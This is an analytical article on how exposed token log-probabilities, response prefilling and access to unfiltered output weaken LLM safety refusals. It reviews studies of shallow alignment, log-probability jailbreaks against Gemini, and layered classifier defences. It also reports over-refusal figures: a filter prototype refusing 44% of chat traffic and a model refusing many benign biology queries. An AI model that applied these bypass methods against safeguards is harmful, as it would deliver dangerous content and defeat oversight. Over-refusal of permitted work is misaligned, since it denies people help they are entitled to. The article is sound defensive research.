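# Exposure of token probabilities in language models and the removal of safety refusals

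## What a language model computes and what an API can show of it

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes how likely each possible next fragment is. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Their developers train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon, and a user who is refused usually sees only a sentence or two of apology. But the model also assigned small probabilities to all the other fragments that could have begun the response. Developers sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send requests and receive responses, and some APIs have returned some of the model's probabilities along with the text.

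Access to these probabilities, or to a model's unfiltered output, can make refusals easier to defeat. The probabilities also matter for measurement, because a developer can test only a tiny share of the full inputs that users might send and would like to know how the model responds to the rest.

### From logits to a response

The fragments are called tokens. Most developers build their vocabulary of tokens by byte-pair encoding. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) explains the method with the string "abcababc". Replacing the most common neighbouring pair, "ab", with a new symbol, "d", gives "dcddc". Replacing "dc" with "e" then gives "ede". On a large body of text, the same procedure gives each common word its own token and splits rare words into several tokens. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive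 Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026).

For each token in the vocabulary the model computes one number, its logit. Logits can be negative and have no fixed total, so they are not yet probabilities. The softmax function converts them. If token i has logit zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every term positive and the division makes the terms add up to 1. Only the gaps between logits matter: a lead of one point multiplies the odds in a token's favour by e, about 2.7, and a lead of five points by about 148.

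Suppose that only three tokens could come first in the response to a harmful request. One begins a refusal and has a logit of 6. The other two begin something else and have logits of 1 and 0.

| First token | Logit | Probability | Log-probability | Probability at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens a refusal | 6 | 0.991 | −0.009 | 0.883 |
| Second token | 1 | 0.007 | −5.009 | 0.073 |
| Third token | 0 | 0.002 | −6.009 | 0.044 |

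A token's log-probability is the natural logarithm of its probability, and API documentation usually calls it a "logprob". A logprob of zero means the token is certain, and more negative values mean less likely tokens.

The program generates text by sampling, which means drawing one token at random according to these probabilities. It appends the token to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence, repeating this until it draws a special token that marks the end. A user who sends the request once will almost certainly see the refusal, but about one sample in 110 starts with one of the other two openings. These openings don't always lead to a harmful answer, because the model computes new probabilities after every token and can still refuse a sentence later.

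Temperature is a number by which the program divides every logit before applying the softmax. At temperature 1, the program samples from the distribution that training produced. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of picking the most likely token approaches 1. Krishnamurthy notes that as the temperature rises without limit, the distribution approaches equal probability for every token in the vocabulary. In the example, the same model avoids the refusal's opening in about one sample in nine at temperature 2 and about one in 19,000 at temperature 0.5.

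The probability of a whole response follows from the probabilities of its tokens. For a request x and a response y made of tokens y₁ to yₙ,

P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Baptista and colleagues call this the autoregressive factorization. Each factor depends on all the tokens before it, so changing the first token can change every later factor. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is one reason programmers prefer log-probabilities. The product also shrinks quickly as a response gets longer. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about seven in ten billion, even though each token was the most likely one at its step. A high probability of refusal is therefore almost always the sum of the probabilities of a very large number of differently worded refusals.

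### What refusal training changes

Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, some of it harmful, and later train it to refuse harmful requests. The simplest refusal training uses the same next-token prediction on harmful requests paired with refusals. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, trained three small open models on 20,000 ordinary instructions with responses and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals. The two larger models then gave safe responses to more than 90% of harmful test requests. They also refused over 20% of harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

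During training of the smallest model, Lu and colleagues tracked the total probability it gave to a fixed list of refusals. For ordinary requests, such as one asking how a hurricane forms, this probability rose to about 10% in the early and middle stages. A user who tried such a request once would probably not have noticed anything.

The other common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A second model, the reward model, learns from human judgements to score responses, and training then shifts the language model towards responses with high scores. Without a constraint, this training tends to badly damage the model's general abilities, so developers subtract a penalty from the score for moving away from the starting model. They measure this movement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The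 textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this penalty as the most popular safeguard of its kind, used in most implementations as of 2026.

The best possible solution to the penalised problem has a simple form. Write P for the probabilities before training, R for the reward and β for the weight of the penalty. The probabilities after training are

P′(y | x) = P(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

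where Z(x) only makes the total come to 1. Training multiplies the probability of each response by a positive factor. A factor can be minute but it cannot be zero, so any response that was possible before training is possible after it. Take a model that was equally likely to refuse a request or comply with it, and give refusals a reward that is higher by 5β. The odds of refusal rise from 1 to about 148, and the model still complies about once in 150 samples. A smaller β pushes harder, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that in the limit all the probability gathers on the best-rewarded responses among those the starting model could already produce.

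Real training only approximates this optimum, so the formula does not predict how much probability a particular model leaves on harmful answers, but it does suggest that some would remain even after careful training. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) explains that the optimum keeps some probability of bad outputs wherever the starting model had any, and that a developer who wants less must accept a lower penalised reward. Refusal training therefore changes the probabilities of responses without eliminating any of them, and much of the change falls on the first few tokens of the response.

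Many developers deploy a model with one filter that checks the request before the model receives it and another that checks the model's output. When either filter intervenes, the user may receive a refusal that the model didn't write.

### Levels of access

The developer decides how much of this a user can see or alter. The table lists the levels of access from least to most.

| Access | What the user gains |
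|---|---|
| Filtered text | A response or a refusal, with no sign of how close the alternatives were |
| Text with top-k log-probabilities | The k likeliest tokens at each position, including the runners-up to a refusal |
| Control over tokens | Influence over which tokens appear, and so over what the model goes on to write |
| Unfiltered output | What the model generated before any outside filter blocked or changed it |
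| A helpful-only model | Responses from a version that follows instructions and has no training to refuse |
| The weights | Every probability, no filters but the user's own, and the freedom to retrain the model |

Users can control tokens in two ways. The first is a logit bias, which *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) defines as a number the user adds to a chosen token's logit before the softmax. A bias of b multiplies that token's odds relative to any other token by eᵇ. The second is to write the start of the response and let the model continue it. This works because the model does not distinguish text it generated from text it received. Krishnamurthy notes that once generation starts, even the user's request is just the first part of the sequence.

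*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of how outsiders can audit AI systems, ranks the weights strictly above log-probabilities, since anyone with the weights can compute the log-probabilities, and ranks log-probabilities above plain text. The helpful-only model is harder to place. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes it as "black-box" access, along with the option of switching filters off, because an evaluator who has either one still sees only text, and puts log-probabilities a step higher. That scale measures how far into the model an evaluator can look. The table above gives more weight to how many safeguards remain between the user and a harmful answer, and by that measure a helpful-only model that returns only text is a much larger concession than a few log-probabilities.

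Text-only access does not hide the probabilities completely either. A user can send the same request many times and count how often each token comes first. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) describes this method for models whose APIs withhold log-probabilities. It takes many more requests, since the third token in the example appears only about once in 400 samples, while an API that returns the top three log-probabilities shows it in a single response. Log-probabilities therefore help honest evaluators, and Charnock and colleagues recommend them partly because they allow a direct estimate of how a model tends to behave, with less dependence on chance in sampling.

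### The refusal probability of a request

The refusal probability r(x) is the chance that a response sampled for a request x is a refusal, whether it comes from the model or a filter around it. If x should be refused, 1 − r(x) is its failure probability. Such a failure may be harmless, since a response that is not a refusal can still be useless.

In principle, for a model without filters, r(x) is the sum of P(y | x) over every response y that counts as a refusal, but nobody can list all such responses. Lu and colleagues summed over a few dozen set phrases such as "I cannot", which is convenient for tracking a trend during training but misses refusals worded differently. So r(x) usually has to be estimated, and the estimate is meaningful only if its author fixes three things.

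One is the sampling settings. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures with five random seeds each, and had another language model label each response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. The label changed between seeds for an average of 7.8% of requests at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. The rate of full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, perhaps because the responses had become less coherent, although the three-token example might suggest that compliance rises with temperature. Even at temperature 0, one of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave identical text across all five seeds for only 17.6% of requests, which Larsen attributes to rounding differences in the hardware. This is a single-author preprint on small models, and larger ones may vary less, but it is enough to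 show that a figure for r(x) is incomplete without the temperature.

A developer can also place system instructions ahead of the user's message, and these may tell the model to decline certain subjects. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to see these instructions, who otherwise may mistake a refusal caused by the instructions for a lack of ability. Larsen's tests used no system instructions, so his figures do not directly apply to a product that has them.

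Then there is the rule that decides what counts as a refusal, and here I suspect most disagreements between published figures begin.

Larsen ran two judge models over the same 35,005 responses, and they agreed on 89.1% of the labels. His results depended more on how he classified partial answers. Across all settings, the label changed at least once for 24.9% of requests when partial answers had their own category, 17.8% when they counted as compliance, and 11.4% when they counted as refusals. Newer training methods make such answers more common. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give fewer flat refusals and more partial answers that leave out actionable detail and suggest something safer. A strict rule would score many of these responses as failures, while a lenient one would score them all as refusals.

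Once the settings, the instructions and the rule are fixed, r(x) has a definite value for each request. The first question is what changes when a user can see or steer the probabilities behind a refusal, or read the output before a filter acts. The second is what a developer who has estimated r(x) for some requests can infer about untested ones.

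## Why seeing token probabilities makes a refusal easier to undo

A refusal and a harmful answer to the same request usually diverge within the first few tokens. If refusal training mainly changes the probabilities at that point, an API that returns log-probabilities for the start of a response exposes the values that largely determine whether the model refuses. Researchers have tested this since 2024, first on models that answer immediately and later on models that reason before they answer.

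### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) made this diagnosis in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They studied two small open models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, both before refusal training (the base model) and after it (the aligned model). The test set had 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, and GPT-4 judged whether each response was harmful.

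The aligned models word their refusals very similarly. Llama began its responses to 96.1% of the requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To test how much of the models' safety depends on such openings, Qi and colleagues started the base models' responses with one of five short refusals and let the models continue. The table shows the share of responses that GPT-4 judged harmful.

| Model | Base model | Base model made to begin with a refusal | Aligned model |
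|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68.6% | 2.1% to 16.4% | 0% |
| Gemma-7B | 85.4% | 1.0% to 14.1% | 2.1% |

The longest of the five openings gave the lowest rates of harmful answers. Nobody had trained the base models to refuse, but they had learned from their training text that a passage that begins by declining something rarely goes on to provide it. A developer could therefore get most of the visible safety of an aligned model by changing only the probabilities of the first few tokens.

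That result only shows that the shortcut exists. To see whether real training takes it, Qi and colleagues paired each of the 330 requests with a harmful answer, which they generated with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. They then moved through each answer token by token and compared what the aligned and base models predicted next. At position k the comparison is the KL divergence

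Dₖ = Σᵥ p_aligned(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) × ln [ p_aligned(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) / p_base(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) ]

where v runs over the vocabulary. If the two models predict the same thing, Dₖ is zero. If only two tokens were possible, and the aligned model gave the refusing one a probability of 0.991 where the base model gave it 0.05, Dₖ would be about 2.9. In both model families the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Qi and colleagues call this pattern shallow safety alignment.

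The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Suppose that training cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first token from 0.5 to 0.001 and changes none of the later factors. The answer becomes 500 times less likely, but once that first token is in place, by chance or because a user put it there, the rest of the answer is exactly as likely as it was in the base model. Measurements by Qi and colleagues fit this account. When they controlled the start of the response, the share of harmful outputs from the aligned models rose from near zero to over 50%. When they retrained the aligned Llama model, the share rose from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the retraining changed the probabilities of the first few tokens most.

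Some of the fall in divergence, though, would probably appear between any pair of related models. Text becomes more predictable as it goes on, so two language models given the same hundred tokens will tend to predict similar next tokens, whatever their training. The experiments that fix the opening are better evidence because they measure what the models write after it.

### Why training changes the opening most

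Qi and colleagues offer a separate explanation for each common kind of training. When a model learns from written examples, the examples are refusals from the first word, since nobody naturally writes half a harmful answer and then declines to finish it. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the language model's own responses. Once the language model nearly always opens with a refusal, the reward model rarely scores a response with a harmful opening, so training has little opportunity to correct what follows one.

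*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general explanation, based on how hard training pushes on each token. If the model gives probability p to a token in the example response, the training loss for that token is −ln p, and the slope of that loss with respect to the token's own logit is p − 1. The size of the slope is the strength of the push, so a token with a probability of 0.02 gets a push of 0.98, and a token with a probability of 0.95 gets a push of 0.05. The opening "I cannot" is unlikely in a base model's response to a harmful request, so training pushes hard on it. Once those words are there, the base model already gives a high probability to the rest of the refusal, so training pushes on it only weakly.

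Lyu and colleagues checked the premise on 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. In both base models they tried, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening and then levelled off, in harmful answers as well as refusals. Their theorem assumes that this probability approaches 1, but the measured values were closer to 0.5. They describe this as high for open-ended prose and say it supports a softer version of the assumption. At 0.5 the push is still half its maximum, so the argument explains why the opening changes more than the rest but does not fully explain why the rest would hardly change.

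*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes shallow refusals to the structure of the training loss. According to the paper, early tokens are part of the context for every later prediction, so the parameters behind them are corrected by many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes only to its own term. The same would be true of training a model to write poetry or code. If this were the whole cause, every method of refusal training should produce shallow refusals, but some evidence from 2026 suggests otherwise.

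### Newer models and other kinds of training

Two studies support the diagnosis. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports that base and aligned models differ most at roughly the first ten tokens of a response, and that adding a simple linear component to the base model removes nearly all of the difference there. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) extend the behavioural test to more recent models. By controlling the start of the response, they cut refusal rates from about 100% to below 10% in several open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. The refusal rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 took longer to fall, but it also dropped below 25%.

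Zhang and colleagues measured those rates by searching only the next 50 tokens for set phrases. Like the phrase list of Lu and colleagues, this method misses refusals worded differently. It also misses a model that switches between refusing and complying after those 50 tokens. The drop is too large for these errors to explain all of it, but its direction is more reliable than the exact percentages.

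In the same study, Zhang and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to distinguish harmful continuations from harmless ones using the models' internal activations, the numbers that a model computes on its way to the logits. Its accuracy on held-out examples was above 99.5% across the model families when it read the activations at a suitable marker token. The signal was still present in the activations 2,500 tokens into a harmful answer. Refusal training is therefore shallow in its effect on the output. The model still has a usable internal record that the text is harmful, but in ordinary generation this record has little influence on which token comes next.

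Different training can also change the pattern. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains a model to use its own reasoning to judge requests, then repeats the token-by-token comparison with the base model. The divergence stayed high across positions on a safety dataset and low on general text. This is evidence that early tokens don't have to dominate under every training method. However, the developers were testing their own method, and a large divergence shows only that the model's predictions changed. A model could differ greatly from its base version at every position and still be easy to persuade out of a refusal.

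### Models that reason before answering

Many current models generate a chain of thought, or working text, before the response. The opening of the response then no longer comes directly after the request, and the choice between refusing and complying could form anywhere in that text.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, looked for where four open reasoning models decide to refuse. They generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 requests, some plainly harmful and some borderline, and sampled five responses from each chain. An automatic judge scored how far each response complied. If the request alone determined how far a model complied, responses from different chains would vary no more than responses from the same chain. In all four models, fixing the chain reduced the variation substantially. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation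 of the scores, which range from 0 to 1, fell to 0.003 once the chain was fixed.

They then regenerated the rest of the text from successive points in the chain, using the 32 requests per model on which the outcome varied most. In a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate the larger model's output), the first sentence of the chain often settled the outcome. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had explicitly trained to reason about its safety policies, the outcome settled more gradually. The distilled model has much the same weakness as a chat model without reasoning, but at the start of the chain. This pattern may not hold for requests that the models nearly always refuse, because the test used only requests on which the chain mattered most.

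The end of the reasoning chain can also matter. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier to predict refusal from a model's activations and applied it at every position. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the predicted chance of refusal rose during the reasoning, stayed high, and then dropped abruptly over the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models, including Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop. The classifier was trained only on activations at the final position of each example, so applying it in the middle of a chain involves some extrapolation. A causal test supports their finding. Disabling about 3% of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between positions, reduced the rate of harmful responses to below 10%.

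*ShallowDefend* (2026) examines a model trained to assess each request before deciding how to respond. The divergence between the trained and untrained versions spreads over the whole assessment, peaks near the token that records the decision, and then fades. The paper presents this as the removal of a single point of attack, but the peak suggests that a decisive stretch of tokens remains, though it is longer and comes later.

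For a reasoning model, the refusal probability is an average over the chains c that the model might generate:

r(x) = Σ_c P(c | x) × r(x, c)

Here r(x, c) is the probability that the model refuses request x after producing chain c. Suppose that 70% of chains almost always lead to a refusal and 30% almost never do. Then r(x) is about 0.7, but the log-probabilities at the start of any one response will suggest a figure near 1 or near 0, because they depend on the chain the model happened to produce. A user therefore learns less about the request from them than from the log-probabilities of a model that answers immediately.

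### What a probability adds to a refusal

With text-only access, each sample shows only whether the model refused. A model that refuses 99% of the time and one that refuses 99.9999% of the time will usually both return an apology, possibly in the same words, but log-probabilities show how close each model came to complying.

The cost of finding this out from text alone follows from elementary statistics. If an event has probability p in each independent sample, the chance of seeing it at least once in n samples is

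1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this comes to 63%. More than a third of people who drew 1,000 samples would see only refusals, and they could not tell this request from one that the model never answers. Raising the chance of seeing at least one answer to 95% takes about 3,000 samples.

A single sighting is still a poor estimate of p. The estimate from n samples is the share of them in which the event occurred, and its standard error as a fraction of p is

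√((1 − p) / (n × p))

Setting this to 10% and solving for n gives 99,900 samples when p is 0.001. The number grows in inverse proportion to p, as the table shows.

| Probability of the event | Log-probability | Chance of seeing it in 1,000 samples | Samples for a 10% relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.3 | almost 100% | 900 |
| 0.01 | −4.6 | over 99.99% | 9,900 |
| 0.001 | −6.9 | 63% | 99,900 |
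| 0.0001 | −9.2 | 9.5% | about 1 million |
| 0.000001 | −13.8 | 0.1% | about 100 million |

Log-probabilities make it possible to calculate how likely a continuation is without waiting for the model to produce it. Suppose the five tokens of a specified continuation have log-probabilities of −6.0, −0.4, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.1, each given the tokens before it. These sum to −6.9, which is a probability of about 0.001. The five numbers replace 100,000 samples and have no sampling error. The figures are invented, but they follow the shallow pattern, in which nearly all of the improbability is in the first token. Where a model's refusals are shallow in this way, the first number is enough for a rough estimate of the continuation's probability.

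Token probabilities help most when a user bases each request on the responses to earlier ones. Suppose a change of wording raises the probability that the model fails to refuse from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Someone who sees only text will very likely get a refusal both times and conclude that the change did nothing. If the API shows the log-probability of the token that begins a compliant answer, the user will see it rise by about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, and can tell that the change helped.

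An API that returns log-probabilities only for the text it generated shows the most likely alternatives to the refusal at each position, but not what would have followed them. In the five-token example, a user who received a refusal could see the token with log-probability −6.0 if the list was long enough to include it, but would get no direct information about the other four. A harmful answer can also take many forms, so the probability of any single form is a lower bound on the elicitation probability, and often far below it.

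### Measured comparisons

Only a few studies have measured how much this helps against a commercial model. The clearest figures come from *JULI* (Wang, Hu and Wagner, 2025, revised 2026), which tested Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its method used the top five log-probabilities and control over the response so far, and it raised the model's score for harmful information from 0.06 to 3.19. The best text-only method in the comparison reached 1.38. *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models* (Qian, Zhou and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) reports the best or second-best attack results on open-weight models and also tests OpenAI's older GPT-4o through its exposed top-k log-probabilities.

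Wang and colleagues gave each response three scores. A publicly available reward model produced the first, and GPT-4o-mini produced the second, called the Harmful Score. GPT-4 produced the third, their own Harmful Info Score, which gives more weight to how informative the response is. Each cell below gives the result with log-probabilities, then the result of the best text-only method.

| Model | Reward-model score | Harmful Score | Harmful Info Score |
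|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.37 v 2.39 | 4.19 v 2.52 | 3.19 v 1.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.58 v 3.41 | 2.52 v 3.13 | 1.74 v 1.33 |
| Llama 3 8B, behind a simulated API | 2.91 v 3.54 | 3.12 v 2.87 | 2.21 v 0.87 |

The log-probability method leads on all three measures on Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, it leads only on the measure that its own authors designed.

Wang and colleagues make a reasonable case for the Harmful Info Score. They argue that the two older measures give high scores to responses that merely agree to help or that contain gibberish. To check, two of the authors rated 120 responses by hand and measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. The Harmful Info Score reached 0.53 against the human ratings, close to the 0.56 between the two humans. The Harmful Score reached 0.20 and the reward model 0.02. But all 120 responses came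 from small open models and none from Gemini. The Harmful Info Score also rated the responses as more harmful than the humans did, averaging 1.88 against their 1.48.

The lead on Gemini 2.5 Flash is also small, at 0.41 points. When Wang and colleagues repeated their method on Llama 3 8B with five random seeds, the Harmful Info Score varied by more than that, from 2.30 to 2.82. The result for Gemini 2.5 Pro is much too large for variation of this size to explain. Wang and colleagues suggest that more capable models are more exposed because they know more, but two Gemini models are not enough to establish a trend.

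A harder problem is that the comparison changes two kinds of access at once. The text-only method controlled only the request, while the log-probability method also controlled the response as it was generated. Qi and colleagues showed that control over the response is powerful even without probabilities. A baseline in *JULI* that fixed only the opening of the response scored 1.21 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, well short of the log-probability method's 3.19. The probabilities therefore probably contributed something, but the baseline also had less control over later tokens. Isolating their effect would require two otherwise identical methods with the same control and the same number of requests, only one of which receives the log-probabilities.

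Wang and colleagues took 100 harmful requests with harmful answers and checked how often each token of the answer was among the model's five most likely tokens at that position. For several models the figure was above 85%, which they read as a sign that the exposed list contains the harmful knowledge. The figure is less alarming than it sounds, because at each position the model had already received the earlier part of the harmful answer, and much of any answer consists of grammar and repeated words that are easy to predict in any context. The tokens that give the dangerous details may well be among those outside the top five.

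Refusals can also be undone without log-probabilities. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews many methods that need only text access, including one with a reported success rate of up to 94% on GPT-4o. It puts methods that rely on output probabilities in a separate class and notes that these may lose much of their effect when an API returns only text. A developer who withholds log-probabilities therefore hinders only that class of methods.

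The claim that exposure makes refusals easier to defeat is better supported. Exposure reduces the number of samples a user needs, which follows from arithmetic and holds for any model whose API returns the relevant tokens. It is less certain how far this saving leads to more harmful answers. The best evidence is one large difference on one commercial model, which was scored by model judges and is partly explained by extra control over the response. The size of the advantage also depends on how many attempts the user would otherwise need. If the model answers a harmful request once in ten samples, log-probabilities save very little, because a user who keeps trying will soon succeed. They save far more if it answers once in a million.

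## Filters outside the model and access to outputs before them

Log-probabilities describe what the model would write, but a filter can withhold an answer from the user after the model has generated it. Someone with access to the unfiltered output can still read that answer.

### The path of a request

A request first reaches the input classifier, usually a smaller language model that estimates how likely the request is to seek forbidden content. If this score passes a threshold, the system returns a refusal instead of an answer from the model. Otherwise the model generates a response, which may itself be a refusal. An output classifier scores this response, often token by token, and stops it if the score passes another threshold.

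For a request x, let i(x) be the chance that the input classifier blocks it, a(x) the chance that the model answers instead of refusing, and c(x) the share of those answers that the output classifier blocks. The failure probability of the whole system is then

1 − r(x) = (1 − i(x)) × a(x) × (1 − c(x))

Any one of the three factors can bring the result close to zero. A system can therefore refuse almost every time even if the model alone would always answer (a(x) = 1).

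Suppose a system has no input classifier, its model answers 5% of harmful requests, and its output classifier catches 98% of those answers. Users then receive answers to 0.1% of harmful requests (0.05 × 0.02). Someone who sees the unfiltered output receives answers to 5%, fifty times as many. If these were the odds for each sample from a single request, a 95% chance of seeing an answer would take about 3,000 samples with the filter and 59 without it.

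The 0.1% figure is right only if the 98% catch rate applies to the harmful answers this model gives. If the developer measured it on a general collection of harmful answers, multiplying the two rates assumes that the model and the classifier fail independently. The invented figures below show what can happen when they don't.

| Kind of request | Share of requests | Model answers | Classifier catches | Gets through |
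|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful | 90% | 1% | 100% | 0% |
| Harmful but disguised | 10% | 41% | 80% | 8.2% |
| All | 100% | 5% | 98% | 0.82% |

The averages are still 5% and 98%, but eight times as many answers get through because the model mostly answers requests on which the classifier is weak. This overlap is likely in practice because both learned from examples of harmful text, so wording that disguises a request's purpose may get past both. An adaptive user increases the overlap by discarding requests that either one stops.

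### Published results for classifiers

Anthropic has published detailed tests of its filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. They used a helpful-only model to generate requests and answers of each kind, then translated and paraphrased them. They trained one language model on this synthetic data to classify requests and another to classify outputs. At each token, the output classifier predicts whether the full response will be harmful. Since the system cannot take back text it has already sent, the later part of training uses the highest score so far as the prediction.

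In a bug-bounty programme, about 183 active participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours trying to get a prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No submission answered all ten with even half the detail that a helpful-only model gave. However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product.

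One submission at first appeared to succeed on every question because a fault in the deployment let participants receive up to 128 unfiltered tokens after the output classifier had correctly flagged the text.

Sharma and colleagues also ran a random tenth of the participants' requests through systems with fewer layers, which provides the most direct evidence of what each layer contributes.

| System | Requests that obtained harmful detail |
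|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| Model with refusal training | about 14% |
| The same, with an input classifier | 2% |
| The same, with input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

Refusal training stopped about an eighth of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, and the two classifiers stopped 96% of the rest. Refusal training probably stopped so few because participants had changed the questions so much that even a model without safeguards no longer gave the information they wanted. On these requests, someone with unfiltered output from the ordinary model would have done almost as well as someone with a helpful-only model.

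A later version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of attempts to obtain chemical-weapons information from 86% to 4.4%, according to *Exstill* (2026), which compares how AI companies screen their traffic. Refusals on ordinary Claude.ai traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the cost of running the model rose by 23.7%.

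Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, then made three changes. They used an "exchange classifier" that reads the output together with the user's request, because some outputs look harmless unless one knows the request. They also split the screening into two stages. The first classifier uses little compute and screens all traffic, passing only suspicious exchanges to a second that uses more. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, a classifier like that of Zhang and colleagues, which reuses activations the guarded model has already computed. The second stage combines a probe with a separate language model.

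| System | Result of attempts to defeat it | False refusals | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers, 2025 | 4.4% succeeded, against 86% without them | 0.38 points more on production traffic | 23.7% on top of the model |
| Exchange classifier | 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 requests | Set to 0.1% on a public set of chats | About 50% more than an input and output pair |
| Two stages, no probes | 5 in 569,000 requests | Second stage set to 0.1% on the same chats | 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier |
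| Two stages with probes | No attack answered all eight questions in full detail | 0.05% of production traffic flagged | 40 times less than the exchange classifier |

A serious vulnerability here means an attack that answered more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Cunningham and colleagues compare the rates in the middle rows with 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 requests for their version of the older design. The exchange classifier's two vulnerabilities in 226,000 requests are weak evidence of an improvement, because about four would be expected at the old rate, and two or fewer would occur by chance about one time in five. The evidence is stronger when combined with results for the two-stage system, in which vulnerabilities were found at nearly the same low rate over more requests. Experts outside the bounty programme later defeated the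 probe-free two-stage system on all questions, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

The reduction in compute is better established. In the system without probes, the first stage uses about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit per exchange, the average total is 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total, the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. A probe removes most of that share because it does almost no new computation. *Exstill* puts the resulting overhead at roughly 1% of compute on traffic to Claude Opus 4.

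In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a two-stage filter sometimes did slightly better than the strongest classifier alone, which they attribute to uncorrelated errors between the stages. They warn that this advantage may disappear against an attacker, who only needs to find requests that the weak first stage reliably clears. Probes may also be more exposed to direct attack, since they depend on the activations of the model under attack. Wording that changes those activations enough to make the model answer could plausibly weaken the probe too. This remains a conjecture, because the study did not test attacks aimed at the probes.

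Low rates of false refusal are averages over all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons. A filter with a rate of 0.05% could still refuse half of all harmless questions on a subject that comes up in one conversation in 1,000. Sharma and colleagues noticed a larger rise in refusals on chemistry questions, and *BioFirewall* (2026) gives an outside measurement for biology. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 82.8% of the toxin sequences in the test and 37.6% of the benign ones, while the older Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. The effect on a biologist is the same whether the model or a filter refuses, and the results do not separate the two.

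### Refusals that contain no text

A filter's refusal can look different from a model's. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) describes encountering such refusals in September 2026 while checking whether text from Claude Fable 5.1 carries a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies generated text. His requests were harmless, and most asked the model to complete a sentence such as "I ate" with a long number and a fruit from a list. Fable 5.1 refused between 0.1% and 96% of them, depending on the wording. Each refused request returned an empty text and a code giving the reason as "cyber".

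Desyatirikov takes the pattern of refusals as a sign, but not proof, that the system decided whether to refuse based on the request. The system refused none of 2,304 requests when a 40-digit number was written in them without spaces, but it refused 44% when the same digits were separated by spaces. The model was supposed to write the number without spaces in both cases, so a classifier reacting only to the answer should have produced similar refusal rates.

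The two runs did not use the same sentence openings. The run with spaces used ten, and its refusals were concentrated on two that the compact run left out. A further run with spaces used only the other eight openings, with a different number, and still drew refusals for 37% of requests. So the openings cannot explain most of the difference in refusals. Two other Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, refused nothing in the same tests, which suggests the cause was specific to Fable 5.1's safeguards.

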